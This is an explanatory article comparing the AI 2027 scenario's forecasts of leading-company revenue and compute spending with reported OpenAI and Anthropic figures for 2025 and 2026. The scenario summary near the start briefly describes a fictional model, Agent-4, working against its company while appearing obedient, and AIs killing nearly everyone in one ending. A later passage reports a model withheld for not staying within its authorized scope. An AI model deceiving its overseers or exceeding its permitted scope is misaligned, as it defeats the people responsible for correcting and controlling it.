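# Revenue and compute spending in the AI 2027 scenario, compared with reported figures for 2025 and 2026

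## What AI 2027 is, and what its financial figures measure

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. It follows the development of artificial intelligence from mid-2025, when AI agents are clumsy and expensive, to the end of 2027, when AI outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task, and into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI in 2024, published it on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* also gives dated figures for the leading AI company's revenue and valuation, and for what that company and the rest of the world spend on computing power. Several of those dates have now passed, so readers can compare the figures with what real companies have reported.

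AI 2027 has five authors. Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in which he foresaw chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was finishing his studies in computer science at Harvard, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them engaging, and Dean, working part-time, forecast security and compute (computing power). Most of the financial figures come from Dean's forecasts. The compute forecast was finished early, and the team used it more or less directly in the story.

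The scenario centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American AI developer whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 it is building the world's largest datacenters and has a new model, Agent-1, that is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than without AI. China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, begins to pool its laboratories' chips and researchers in the summer of 2026. At the end of 2026 OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than Agent-1. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year.

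After that the AI systems do more and more of the work of improving themselves. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal the model in February. In March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and it works against the company while appearing obedient. In October a whistleblower leaks the warning signs to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

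### How firm a forecast it was

The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, and not their median. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives even odds that the event has happened, and it can be later than the mode when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Lifland lists the medians for artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and both have since changed their dates.

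Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 until January 2025 and moved to 2028 in February, when the draft was nearly done. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because moving everything would have been annoying. He suggested that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Events running somewhat behind the story would therefore be roughly what its authors expected.

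AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, partly because those years were nearer and partly because the forecast for them relies heavily on straight-line extrapolation of compute, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, the scenario has AI speeding up research, so progress outpaces those trends. AI 2027 says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it depicts.

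The status of revenue, which is not on that list of straight lines, is less clear. In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement behind most of the money figures, Dean (2025) calls his sections on chip production and distribution relatively informed and independent of the story. He calls the later sections, including the one on revenue and costs, "far more conditional" on the scenario's rapid capability gains, yet he labels that financial section "Uncertain but informed", as he does the one on chip production. The two descriptions probably apply to different years, since the entries for 2025 and 2026 can stand as an ordinary trend forecast, while the entry for 2027 makes little sense without Agent-3. On the forum LessWrong, where he comments as romeo, Dean defended the 2027 figure as potentially conservative given the capabilities in the story, but agreed with a critic that it would be a bad median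 forecast without that condition.

### OpenBrain stands for whoever is ahead

AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out an existing one. In the same exchange on LessWrong, Dean explained that OpenBrain's revenue is approximately the highest revenue among OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind (counting only its AI revenue), and any other contender. If OpenAI earns the most in one year and Anthropic in the next, the scenario's revenue should be compared with OpenAI's in the first year and Anthropic's in the second.

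The expected revenue of whichever company earns the most is also higher than that of any one company named in advance. If two firms are each equally likely to earn $20 billion or $40 billion, independently of one another, each has an expected revenue of $30 billion. The expected revenue of the larger is $35 billion, because there is a three-in-four chance that at least one of them earns $40 billion. An accurate forecast for OpenBrain can therefore look too high when compared with OpenAI's revenue. A forecast for OpenBrain that only extrapolates OpenAI's trend will tend to be too low.

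romeo attached a caveat to his own formula. In the story OpenBrain leads in capability, which the authors measure by how much AI speeds up the company's research, and the company with the most capable AI need not be the one that earns the most. The scenario never has to face this, since OpenBrain is one company and leads in both. In the real industry the two could separate, and then the maximum picks out the top earner whether or not it has the best model.

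The figures still draw on OpenAI. Dean started from OpenAI's accounts for the years before 2025 and, when dividing up the world's chips, assumed for illustration that OpenAI would still lead in 2027.

### Where the figures stand

Most readers see the figures on the scenario's web page, where a side panel changes as the story advances. For the end of 2026, the panel becomes a fuller dashboard showing OpenBrain's revenue, compute costs and electricity use, along with the world's spending on AI. Some figures appear only in notes. In one note, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has AI companies' revenues tripling over 2025 and OpenBrain's valuation reaching $1 trillion, and it refers readers to Dean's supplement for details.

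That supplement holds the yearly tables and refers to a revenue study by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to several parts of the project. The study, *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, sets out, product line by product line, how OpenAI could reach about $100 billion of annual recurring revenue by mid-2027. It is a worked example of a fast path, which FutureSearch did not regard as the likely one. In a companion piece published the same day as the scenario, *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) rated $100 billion "possible but uncertain" and expected the scenario's developments to come much later than its authors did.

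### Measures that are easy to confuse

The most common revenue figure for an AI company is its annualized revenue, or run rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects such reports, defines it as recent revenue, for example last month's, extrapolated over one year. A company that took in $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion, regardless of what it earned in earlier months. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) counts only recurring or stable sources and leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI thinks the two figures are probably similar for most AI companies, but warns that accounting practices may differ between firms and that companies sometimes make false claims. Calendar-year revenue is what the company booked between January and December. It is close to the run rate for a mature business, but far from it for one whose revenue triples in a year. The scenario's sources use both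 measures.

Gross and net revenue differ when a company sells through a partner. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $20, the developer can report $100 (gross) or $80 (net). The choice doesn't affect how much cash the developer receives, but it can change which of two rivals appears to be ahead, and press reports often omit it. In a later forecast of OpenAI's run rate, FutureSearch considered a management expectation of $70 billion or more for the end of 2026, but nobody had specified whether that figure was gross or net. If it was gross, the forecast puts the net figure in the low-to-mid $60 billions. That difference of roughly a tenth is one forecaster's estimate, not an audited figure.

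A valuation is the price that investors put on a whole company when they buy part of it. A pre-money valuation excludes the cash they are investing, and a post-money valuation includes it. If investors put $10 billion into a company valued at $90 billion pre-money, its post-money valuation is $100 billion and they own a tenth of it. AI 2027 does not specify which kind of valuation its $1 trillion figure is. The difference matters less at that scale than for a small firm, though a very large round can still change the figure by several percent.

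The compute figures are the easiest to misread, because a year's compute spending is a flow, the money a company pays over twelve months to rent or run chips, while the value of the chips in use is a stock built up over several years. Dean's numbers for the Nvidia H100, the industry standard chip in 2024, show how the two relate. In his romeo comments he assumed a rental price of $2.50 an hour, or about $22,000 a year, and in his supplement he put the total cost of owning one at $40,000. He estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute bill at about $6 billion, enough to rent an average of 274,000 H100s through the year. Owning those chips would have cost about $11 billion.

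The 2026 dashboard gives both kinds of figure for OpenBrain. Its compute costs are $40 billion, marked "2026 annual". Its "capital expenditure" is $200 billion, which the small print describes as "cost of ownership of OpenBrain's active compute". In company accounts, capital expenditure means money spent on long-lived assets during a period. The $200 billion is the cost of all the compute OpenBrain is using, much of which other companies own, since Dean has the leading company renting its chips until it starts to build its own datacenters in late 2026. The dashboard's $1 trillion of "global AI capex" has the same small print, so neither number is comparable with what Microsoft or Amazon spent in 2026.

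### From run rate to calendar revenue

Run rates and calendar totals can be converted into one another if the company's growth over the year is reasonably steady. Let R be the run rate at the end of December, and let revenue grow by a constant factor g over the year. At a point t of the way through the year (0 on 1 January, 1 on 31 December) the run rate is R × g^(t − 1). Adding this up over the whole year, which means integrating from 0 to 1, gives

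calendar revenue = R × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. With g = 3 the numerator is 0.667 and ln 3 is 1.099, so calendar revenue is about 0.61 of the year-end run rate. Dean expects the leading company to reach a run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. If its revenue triples over that year, it books about $30 billion.

| Growth over the year (g) | Calendar revenue as a share of year-end run rate | Booked revenue if the year ends at a $50B run rate |
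|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.82 | $41B |
| 2 | 0.72 | $36B |
| 3 | 0.61 | $30B |
| 4 | 0.54 | $27B |
| 10 | 0.39 | $20B |

The formula uses the run rate on the last day of the year. Companies usually quote December's revenue times twelve, which is slightly lower. If revenue triples over the year, the year's revenue, summed by month, is 0.64 of the run rate on that basis, instead of 0.61. The share is also higher when growth comes early in the year and lower when it comes late.

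OpenAI's 2025 figures can test whether steady growth is a fair assumption. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualized revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from roughly $6 billion the year before. Steady growth between those two points would put annualized revenue at about $12.7 billion in mid-August. Epoch AI (2025) gives a similar figure for that month, $13 billion, although it starts the year at $5 billion. The formula then gives calendar-year revenue of roughly $11 billion to $12 billion, and a little more if annualized revenue ended the year well above $20 billion.

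That total is close enough to the August run rate that the two can be confused. In November 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025) described a dispute over reports of "$13 billion a year", which fits the August run rate and a plausible calendar-year total about equally well. If a company's revenue triples every year, its run rate in mid-July equals its revenue for that whole calendar year. Comparing a forecast of calendar-year revenue with a reported run rate therefore makes such a company look more than five months further along than it is.

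## The revenue the scenario gives its leading company

Dean's table of annual revenue for OpenBrain covers five years. The first two figures are OpenAI's revenue, rounded, and the other three are Dean's forecasts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $1B | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Multiple of the previous year | – | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The forecast gets from $4 billion to $140 billion by starting with OpenAI's growth between 2023 and 2024 and assuming that it gradually slows. It gives no formula for the slowdown, so the rate is a judgment, and it affects the result considerably. If revenue kept quadrupling each year, it would reach $256 billion in 2027.

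Rounding also has a small effect on the growth rates. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), a May 2025 forecast, puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion. From that base, $14 billion in 2025 is a 3.8-fold increase, slightly more than the previous year's 3.7-fold increase, so growth doesn't slow until 2026. OpenAI expected $12.7 billion for 2025.

Dean expected agents to sustain revenue growth by attracting customers who would pay far more than ChatGPT subscribers. These customers would buy products such as "drop-in remote workers", AIs that a company could put to work much like a new employee working from home. As a result, a growing share of revenue would come from businesses.

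The table's revenue figure for 2027 depends on this much more than its figures for earlier years. In Dean's compute tables, the share of OpenBrain's chips that serves customers shrinks in 2027 as the company moves more of them to research. Dividing each year's revenue by the number of chips that serve customers gives about $47,000 per H100-equivalent (computing power equal to one H100 chip) in 2025, $40,000 in 2026 and $78,000 in 2027. OpenBrain therefore has to earn almost twice as much from the same amount of computing power in 2027 as in 2026, while delaying the release of its best models.

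### Two paths in one forecast

The project also gives OpenBrain's revenue elsewhere, and the figures don't all agree. The 2026 dashboard in *AI 2027* shows revenue of $35 billion, marked "2026 annual", which is $10 billion less than the table gives for that year. Dean's supplement also gives the run rate of $50 billion for the end of 2026. AI Futures Project's later self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), uses predicted annualized revenue of $18 billion for the end of 2025 and $55 billion for 2026.

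Most of this difference comes from measuring revenue in different ways. By the conversion formula, a company whose run rate triples over 2026 to reach $55 billion takes in about $33 billion that year, or $35 billion if the run rate is December's revenue times twelve. The dashboard's $35 billion and the graded $55 billion are therefore the same forecast, given first as annual revenue and then as a year-end run rate. The $50 billion run rate is slightly lower.

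The table's $45 billion in revenue for 2026 doesn't fit a year-end run rate of $50 billion. A company that books $45 billion while growing 3.2 times over the year ends it with a run rate of about $75 billion. To book $45 billion and end at a run rate of $50 billion, the company could grow by only about 23% during 2026. It would have to start the year at a run rate of roughly $41 billion, but the same table gives its revenue for all of 2025 as $14 billion.

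Perhaps the table's entries are really run rates under the wrong label, which would bring $45 billion close to $50 billion. The entry for 2024 makes that unlikely. FutureSearch estimates that OpenAI ended 2024 with annual recurring revenue of $6 billion, having booked $3.7 billion over the year, and the table's $4 billion is clearly the booked figure. (The pair also supports the formula, which turns a run rate that tripled to $6 billion into $3.6 billion of booked revenue.)

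The scenario therefore has two revenue paths. The lower path appears to triple each year from that $6 billion, reaching $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $54 billion at the end of 2026. The higher path comes from Dean's table. Below, "about" marks a figure calculated with the formula, and the lower path's figures for 2027 assume that revenue keeps tripling.

| | Lower path | Higher path |
|---|---|---|
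| Revenue booked in 2025 | about $11B | $14B |
| Run rate at the end of 2025 | $18B | about $24B |
| Revenue booked in 2026 | $35B | $45B |
| Run rate at the end of 2026 | $55B | about $75B |
| Run rate in mid-2027 | about $95B | about $130B |
| Revenue booked in 2027 | about $100B | $140B |

The gap between the two revenue paths is wide in dollars, but a company that triples its revenue every year grows by that much in about three months. That difference is small compared with the forecast's uncertainty, but it can determine whether a real company counts as ahead of the scenario or behind it. AI 2027's self-assessment used the lower path.

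### FutureSearch's route to $100 billion

Dean cites FutureSearch's projection in support of his table, but the projection is closer to the lower path. FutureSearch projects $100 billion in mid-2027, when the lower path is at about $95 billion and the table implies about $130 billion.

As part of its case, FutureSearch's May 2025 forecast lists how long some of the largest technology companies took to grow from $1 billion of annual revenue to $100 billion. Microsoft took 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook about 11 and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, six. The time has fallen by roughly 40% per decade. OpenAI passed $1 billion in 2023, so reaching $100 billion in 2027 would take it four years, which Dean describes as the fastest ever but also on trend. Continuing the trend from ByteDance gives nearly four and a half years, so four is slightly faster than the trend, though the difference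 means little with so few companies.

A bigger problem is that the list includes only companies that reached $100 billion. Most companies that reach $1 billion never get that far, so the list can't show how likely OpenAI was to do so. It does show that the fastest climbs have been getting faster, which makes four years less implausible than it sounds.

The other part of the case is FutureSearch's breakdown by product, which starts from the total that the scenario needed:

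| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8B | $14.5B | 3.8x |
| Enterprise tools | $2.3B | $17.4B | 7.6x |
| Agents | $0.5B | $62.6B | 125x |
| Total | $6.6B | $94.5B | 14.3x |

FutureSearch's headline figure is $99 billion, but its breakdown adds up to $94.5 billion. The difference is probably revenue from OpenAI's API, which developers pay to use so that they can build its models into their own software. FutureSearch rejects the API as a major source of growth and leaves it out of the breakdown. Its May forecast is for about $5 billion in API revenue by mid-2027.

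Agents, which barely existed as a business in early 2025, supply about two-thirds of the total. FutureSearch divides them into assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers such as analysts, software engineers, and researchers. Assistants still need human oversight, but FutureSearch treats the others as replacements for workers and prices them accordingly. OpenAI had reportedly considered charging $2,000 a month for a low-end agent, $10,000 for one that develops software and $20,000 for one that does PhD-level research.

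Earning $62.6 billion a year would take 2.6 million agents at $2,000 a month, about 520,000 at $10,000, or about 260,000 at $20,000. The world's office workforce is far larger, so the size of the market isn't much of an obstacle, but the agents have to be good enough to do the jobs. If customers would pay only for assistants at $200 a month, OpenAI would need 26 million subscribers to earn as much. In January 2025, all of its paid consumer plans together had 15.5 million.

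FutureSearch put OpenAI's recurring revenue in early 2025 at about $7 billion and thought it was nearly tripling each year. Tripling annually from there gives between $80 billion and $110 billion by mid-2027, depending on the starting month. The $100 billion total is therefore roughly what the existing trend would produce. The breakdown describes what customers would have to be buying for that trend to continue, and isn't really independent evidence that revenue would reach the total.

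### What FutureSearch actually expected

In May 2025, FutureSearch forecast OpenAI's mid-2027 revenue without assuming the AI 2027 scenario. Its median was $39 billion, with an 80% interval of $11 billion to $70 billion. That implies about a one-in-ten chance of revenue above $70 billion, and the $100 billion route is well above that.

Agents account for nearly all of the difference between the two projections. Revenue from everything else is about $35 billion in the median forecast and $36 billion in the $100 billion route. In the median forecast, agents bring in $3.7 billion, mostly from 1.1 million people paying $200 a month for assistants such as Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports. FutureSearch assumed that OpenAI would be selling no AI software engineers or researchers by mid-2027.

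At the low end, FutureSearch imagined that Microsoft would turn from OpenAI's partner into its competitor, more of OpenAI's senior researchers would leave, and a datacenter shortage would limit sales. OpenAI's revenue could then peak in 2026 and decline. For the high end, OpenAI would have to be first to market with agents that could take over work in customer service, software engineering and research.

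FutureSearch has since replaced that forecast. In June 2026, its *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* gave $42 billion for mid-2027, only slightly more than the forecast from a year earlier. The forecast rose to $64.5 billion and $66 billion in August, and to $92 billion and $95 billion in the autumn. The new 80% interval, $64 billion to $145 billion, barely overlaps the old one. OpenAI's run rate stayed near $25 billion in the spring but was near $50 billion by the end of September, already above what FutureSearch had once expected for mid-2027.

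FutureSearch's central forecast is now about where its fast path was, but the business behind the fast path may not have arrived. FutureSearch attributes the summer's growth to coding, subscriptions and advertising, and advertising wasn't in the 2025 breakdown. Coding is harder to classify because the breakdown counted Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as an agent, so some of this growth is probably agent revenue by FutureSearch's own definition. But selling a coding agent to a programmer is still very different from selling AI engineers to a company at $10,000 a month.

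The size of the revision is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the new forecast. The forecast more than doubled in five months, largely because the latest run rate had doubled, and it could fall if growth stalls.

### The objections of April 2025

Readers disputed the revenue forecast as soon as the scenario came out. One objection was that Dean had drawn his trend from two data points, OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and in 2024. Two annual totals give only one growth rate, which can't show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. Dean, commenting as romeo, acknowledged that the data covered only about two years, but pointed to Epoch AI data with several observations per year. He added that $100 billion seemed plausible to him even without the tripling trend, assuming the AI capabilities the scenario describes.

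The extra observations give a better measurement of how fast revenue was growing in 2024, but the forecast depends on that growth lasting three more years. The only evidence on whether it would last was FutureSearch's list of companies that had kept growing.

Randaly (2025), a pseudonymous critic on LessWrong, made the longest case against the forecast in *Comments on "AI 2027"*. The post called $140 billion in 2027 implausible and noted that OpenAI's own forecast did not pass $125 billion until 2029. This was a fair point at the time, since a company that is raising money has little reason to understate its future revenue. The point looks weaker now. FutureSearch gives OpenAI's internal target for mid-2027 as $62 billion, and FutureSearch's own median forecast is 50% higher.

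Randaly also checked the only estimate that could be verified at the time. FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paid subscribers for April 2025, and the actual figure was 20 million. Randaly argued that the later estimates were therefore likely to be too high as well. That was a reasonable inference, and consumer subscriptions did grow more slowly than FutureSearch had assumed, but OpenAI's total revenue exceeded FutureSearch's median forecast.

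Randaly's most fundamental objection was that FutureSearch seemed to assume OpenAI would have a near-monopoly on agents, much like its position in consumer chatbots. Randaly thought selling to companies was a different business, in which OpenAI had no significant technical advantage. Randaly also doubted that OpenAI could control agents well enough to sell ones that act on their own.

In his answer, romeo argued mainly from the scenario's capabilities. If agents were as able and reliable as those in the story, he could easily imagine a business the size of Microsoft's Productivity and Business Processes segment, which includes Office and brings in around $100 billion a year. He cared less about FutureSearch's exact breakdown than about the general point that a plausible price times a plausible number of subscribers produces that much revenue. He also thought OpenBrain didn't need a monopoly,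 since it could turn its lead of three to nine months into market share.

Randaly replied that even if one assumed the capabilities, the two of them still disagreed about how quickly capabilities turn into revenue. Large software contracts often take longer to close than OpenBrain's lead lasts, and the managers who choose the software may not use it themselves, so the better product doesn't always win.

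### Does the reply hold up?

Dean's condition makes the 2027 figure hard to refute. If the top AI company's 2027 revenue is below $140 billion and its models are weaker than the scenario's, the forecast hasn't failed, because its condition wasn't met. It would clearly fail only if agents as good as the scenario's arrived and revenue still fell short, which nobody can check yet.

The AI Futures Project found that in 2025 its quantitative measures moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. AI's contribution to research was among the measures that lagged, while revenue was closer to the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of the year was about $20 billion, slightly above the lower path's $18 billion but below the roughly $24 billion that the higher path implies.

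This result doesn't fit either side's argument well. If revenue depended as closely on the scenario's capabilities as Dean's reply suggests, it should have fallen behind when they did. Randaly expected revenue to lag behind capabilities, but it held up better than capabilities did. The comparison is rough, because the shortfall in research speed-up comes mainly from the authors lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Customers also don't pay for faster AI research as such, and a model can be well worth its price without speeding up research much. Still, the simplest reading is that the 2025 revenue forecast continued an existing trend, which held, and never depended much on the scenario's capabilities.

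Randaly was right about the facts of market share. The AI Futures Project put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, much less than OpenBrain's in the story. In coding, the largest market for agents so far, FutureSearch gives Anthropic 54% and OpenAI 21%. But the lack of a monopoly mattered less than Randaly expected, because the market grew fast enough for more than one company. The forecast is also for roughly the highest revenue among the leading AI companies, so sales that OpenAI loses to Anthropic can still count toward it if Anthropic comes to earn the most.

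Long sales cycles haven't slowed coding agents much either. By September 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Developers can start using one without waiting for their employer to sign a large contract.

Randaly's worry about control has held up better. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay within its authorized scope reliably enough. FutureSearch still raised its revenue forecast afterwards, so it evidently did not expect the decision to cost OpenAI much revenue by mid-2027. But this reliability matters most for agents that work without supervision, which make up most of the $62.6 billion in the 2025 breakdown. Handing a whole job to an agent is a bigger decision than trying a coding assistant, which a company can cancel after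 a month, so the long contracts and cautious buyers that Randaly described may still slow the adoption of agents.

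## OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported revenue against that path

Until late October 2026, outsiders knew both companies' revenue mainly from executives' remarks, leaks and figures shared with investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, made that company's accounts public. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures. Auditors must check the annual figures in an S-1, but usually not the quarterly ones. OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), so the public still learns its revenue from news reports.

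### Booked revenue

Anthropic had very little revenue at the start of the scenario's revenue series. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion for the third.

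*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. This is the best annual figure available, and it comes from an audited statement that OpenAI hasn't published, as reported by Ed Zitron and verified by the Financial Times. The quarterly figures for 2026 are weaker evidence. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* repeats a report in The Information of roughly $5.7 billion in the first quarter. A Reuters story in Business Standard, *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), gives $6.7 billion for the second. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), attributes the third-quarter figure of $10 billion to one unnamed person.

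| Revenue booked in | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7B | $0.4B |
| 2025 | $13.1B | $4.6B |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7B | $4.7B |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7B | $11.6B |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10B | $17.0B |
| First nine months of 2026 | $22.4B | $33.2B |

(OpenAI's 2024 figure is FutureSearch's. Anthropic's first quarter is its half-year total minus the second quarter, and OpenAI's nine-month total is the sum of its three quarters.)

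The audited total for 2025 also shows that the "$13 billion a year" figure Altman disputed in November 2025 was almost exactly right for the calendar year. He could still fairly call it too low, because OpenAI's annual run rate was already higher. The total is a little more than the $11 billion to $12 billion that steady growth over the year would have produced. OpenAI's growth may have come early in the year, or its run rate may have left out some revenue.

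### Run rates

The scenario's lower path, which its authors use for scoring, gives a run rate for the end of each year, so the comparison needs run rates for the real companies too. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the company's run rates for the ends of 2024 and 2025. More figures are available for Anthropic in 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives four, the last from the announcement of a funding round that Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) places in May. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports the latest two, from Anthropic's filing.

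Anthropic's year-end run rates can be estimated from its accounts. *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (ABC Color, 2026) gives revenue of $2,545 million for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2,040 million for the fourth quarter, 48% more than in the third. If growth was steady, the December 2025 run rate (that month's revenue times twelve) was about $9 billion. There is less evidence for the end of 2024. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the original S-1 gave third-quarter revenue only as 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024. Dividing the third-quarter figure of $16.96 billion by 86 gives about $197 million, and the same method puts the December 2024 run rate at about $1 billion.

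OpenAI's later disclosure has undercut two of the OpenAI figures in the table, $40 billion and nearly $70 billion. The first comes from the Financial Times, as cited in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, and the second from *Scoop*, an Axios report of 29 September (Mills, 2026).

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6B | about $1B | Friar; calculated from Anthropic's accounts |
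| End of 2025 | over $20B | about $9B | Friar; calculated from Anthropic's accounts |
| February 2026 | | $14B | Futurum Group |
| March 2026 | | $19B | Futurum Group |
| Spring 2026 | about $25B | | FutureSearch |
| April 2026 | | $30B | Futurum Group |
| May 2026 | | over $47B | Futurum Group |
| July 2026 | | over $65B | Unnamed sources, in Business Standard |
| August 2026 | $40B (disputed) | | Investors' estimate, in Asianet Newsable |
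| September 2026 | nearly $70B (disputed) | | Unnamed sources, in Mills |
| September 2026 | almost $50B | about $71B | OpenAI to investors, in Business Standard; Anthropic's filing, in NDTV Profit |
| October 2026 | | about $81B | Anthropic's filing, in NDTV Profit |

Anthropic's run rates agree well with its accounts. If the run rate was $65 billion in July, $71 billion in September and halfway between them in August, a twelfth of each adds up to $17.0 billion for the quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports $16.96 billion. So the run rate is probably one month's revenue times twelve, and there's little sign that it overstated revenue, at least in that quarter.

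### Where OpenAI's $70 billion came from

Nine days after the Axios scoop, the same reporter corrected it in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), which put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion. The Financial Times and Reuters reported similar figures that day. OpenAI repeated the $50 billion figure on a call with investors on 10 November, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

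Accounts of the error differ. According to Business Today, investors used Anthropic's method to estimate OpenAI's revenue at $40 billion in August. OpenAI then told them that revenue had grown by 70%, and they applied that growth to the $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. Reuters' source says OpenAI itself indicated to investors that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion. In FutureSearch's reading, OpenAI was near $50 billion at the end of September, and management expected $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

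On OpenAI's own accounting, $50 billion is clearly a better fit with the third-quarter total than $70 billion. At a run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would have taken in about $4.2 billion in September, leaving $5.8 billion for July and August together. That is a pace of $35 billion a year, which is consistent with the second quarter's average pace of $27 billion. At $70 billion, September would account for $5.8 billion, and July and August would have run at only $25 billion a year. Revenue would then have had to dip over the summer and almost triple in a month.

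The $70 billion may still be a useful estimate of OpenAI's revenue under Anthropic's accounting. If OpenAI's revenue grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it started from about $29 billion. Investors put that starting figure at $40 billion, about 36% more. Adding 36% to $50 billion gives $68 billion. Nobody has published the sales data that would show whether 36% was a reasonable adjustment. If it was, OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly equal revenue in September.

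### Sales through cloud partners

Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through their existing cloud accounts. Anthropic reports these sales gross, counting the full amount customers pay as revenue, according to the S-1. The partners' share then appears among Anthropic's sales and marketing costs, according to Futurum Group. OpenAI excludes sales through partners such as Amazon and Google from its run rate.

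Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays the partners about 16% of the revenue earned through them, which would be roughly 8% of its total revenue. But Hindustan Times also reports that fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so they were at least 17% of total revenue in the later period. Reuters may have been describing 2025, when terms could have been different, and the channel partners include companies other than the three cloud providers. Net revenue is therefore between 8% and 17% below the reported figure, though the gap could be slightly larger, since fees and marketing together came to $3.2 billion, or 20% of revenue.

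The table applies these corrections to the two quarters in which Anthropic reported more revenue than OpenAI. All rows below the first are calculated. The gross row uses the 36% that investors seem to have added.

| Basis | OpenAI, Q2 | Anthropic, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $6.7B | $11.6B | $10B | $17.0B |
| Anthropic net of partner fees | $6.7B | $9.6B–$10.7B | $10B | $14.1B–$15.7B |
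| OpenAI grossed up | $9.1B | $11.6B | $13.6B | $17.0B |
| Anthropic's direct sales only | $6.7B | $6.0B | $10B | $8.8B |

Anthropic leads in the first three rows, though either correction narrows its lead. The last row matters only if OpenAI's quarterly figures include no partner sales, as press descriptions of its run rate suggest. In that case, OpenAI still has higher direct sales than Anthropic. But direct sales are only part of revenue. Anthropic receives most of what customers pay through Amazon and Google, and a ranking that excludes this money would understate its size by nearly half.

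Net revenue is probably the fairer basis for comparison with AI 2027. Dean built his series on OpenAI's revenue, and the scenario's company uses its revenue to help pay for computing power, which a fee kept by Amazon cannot do.

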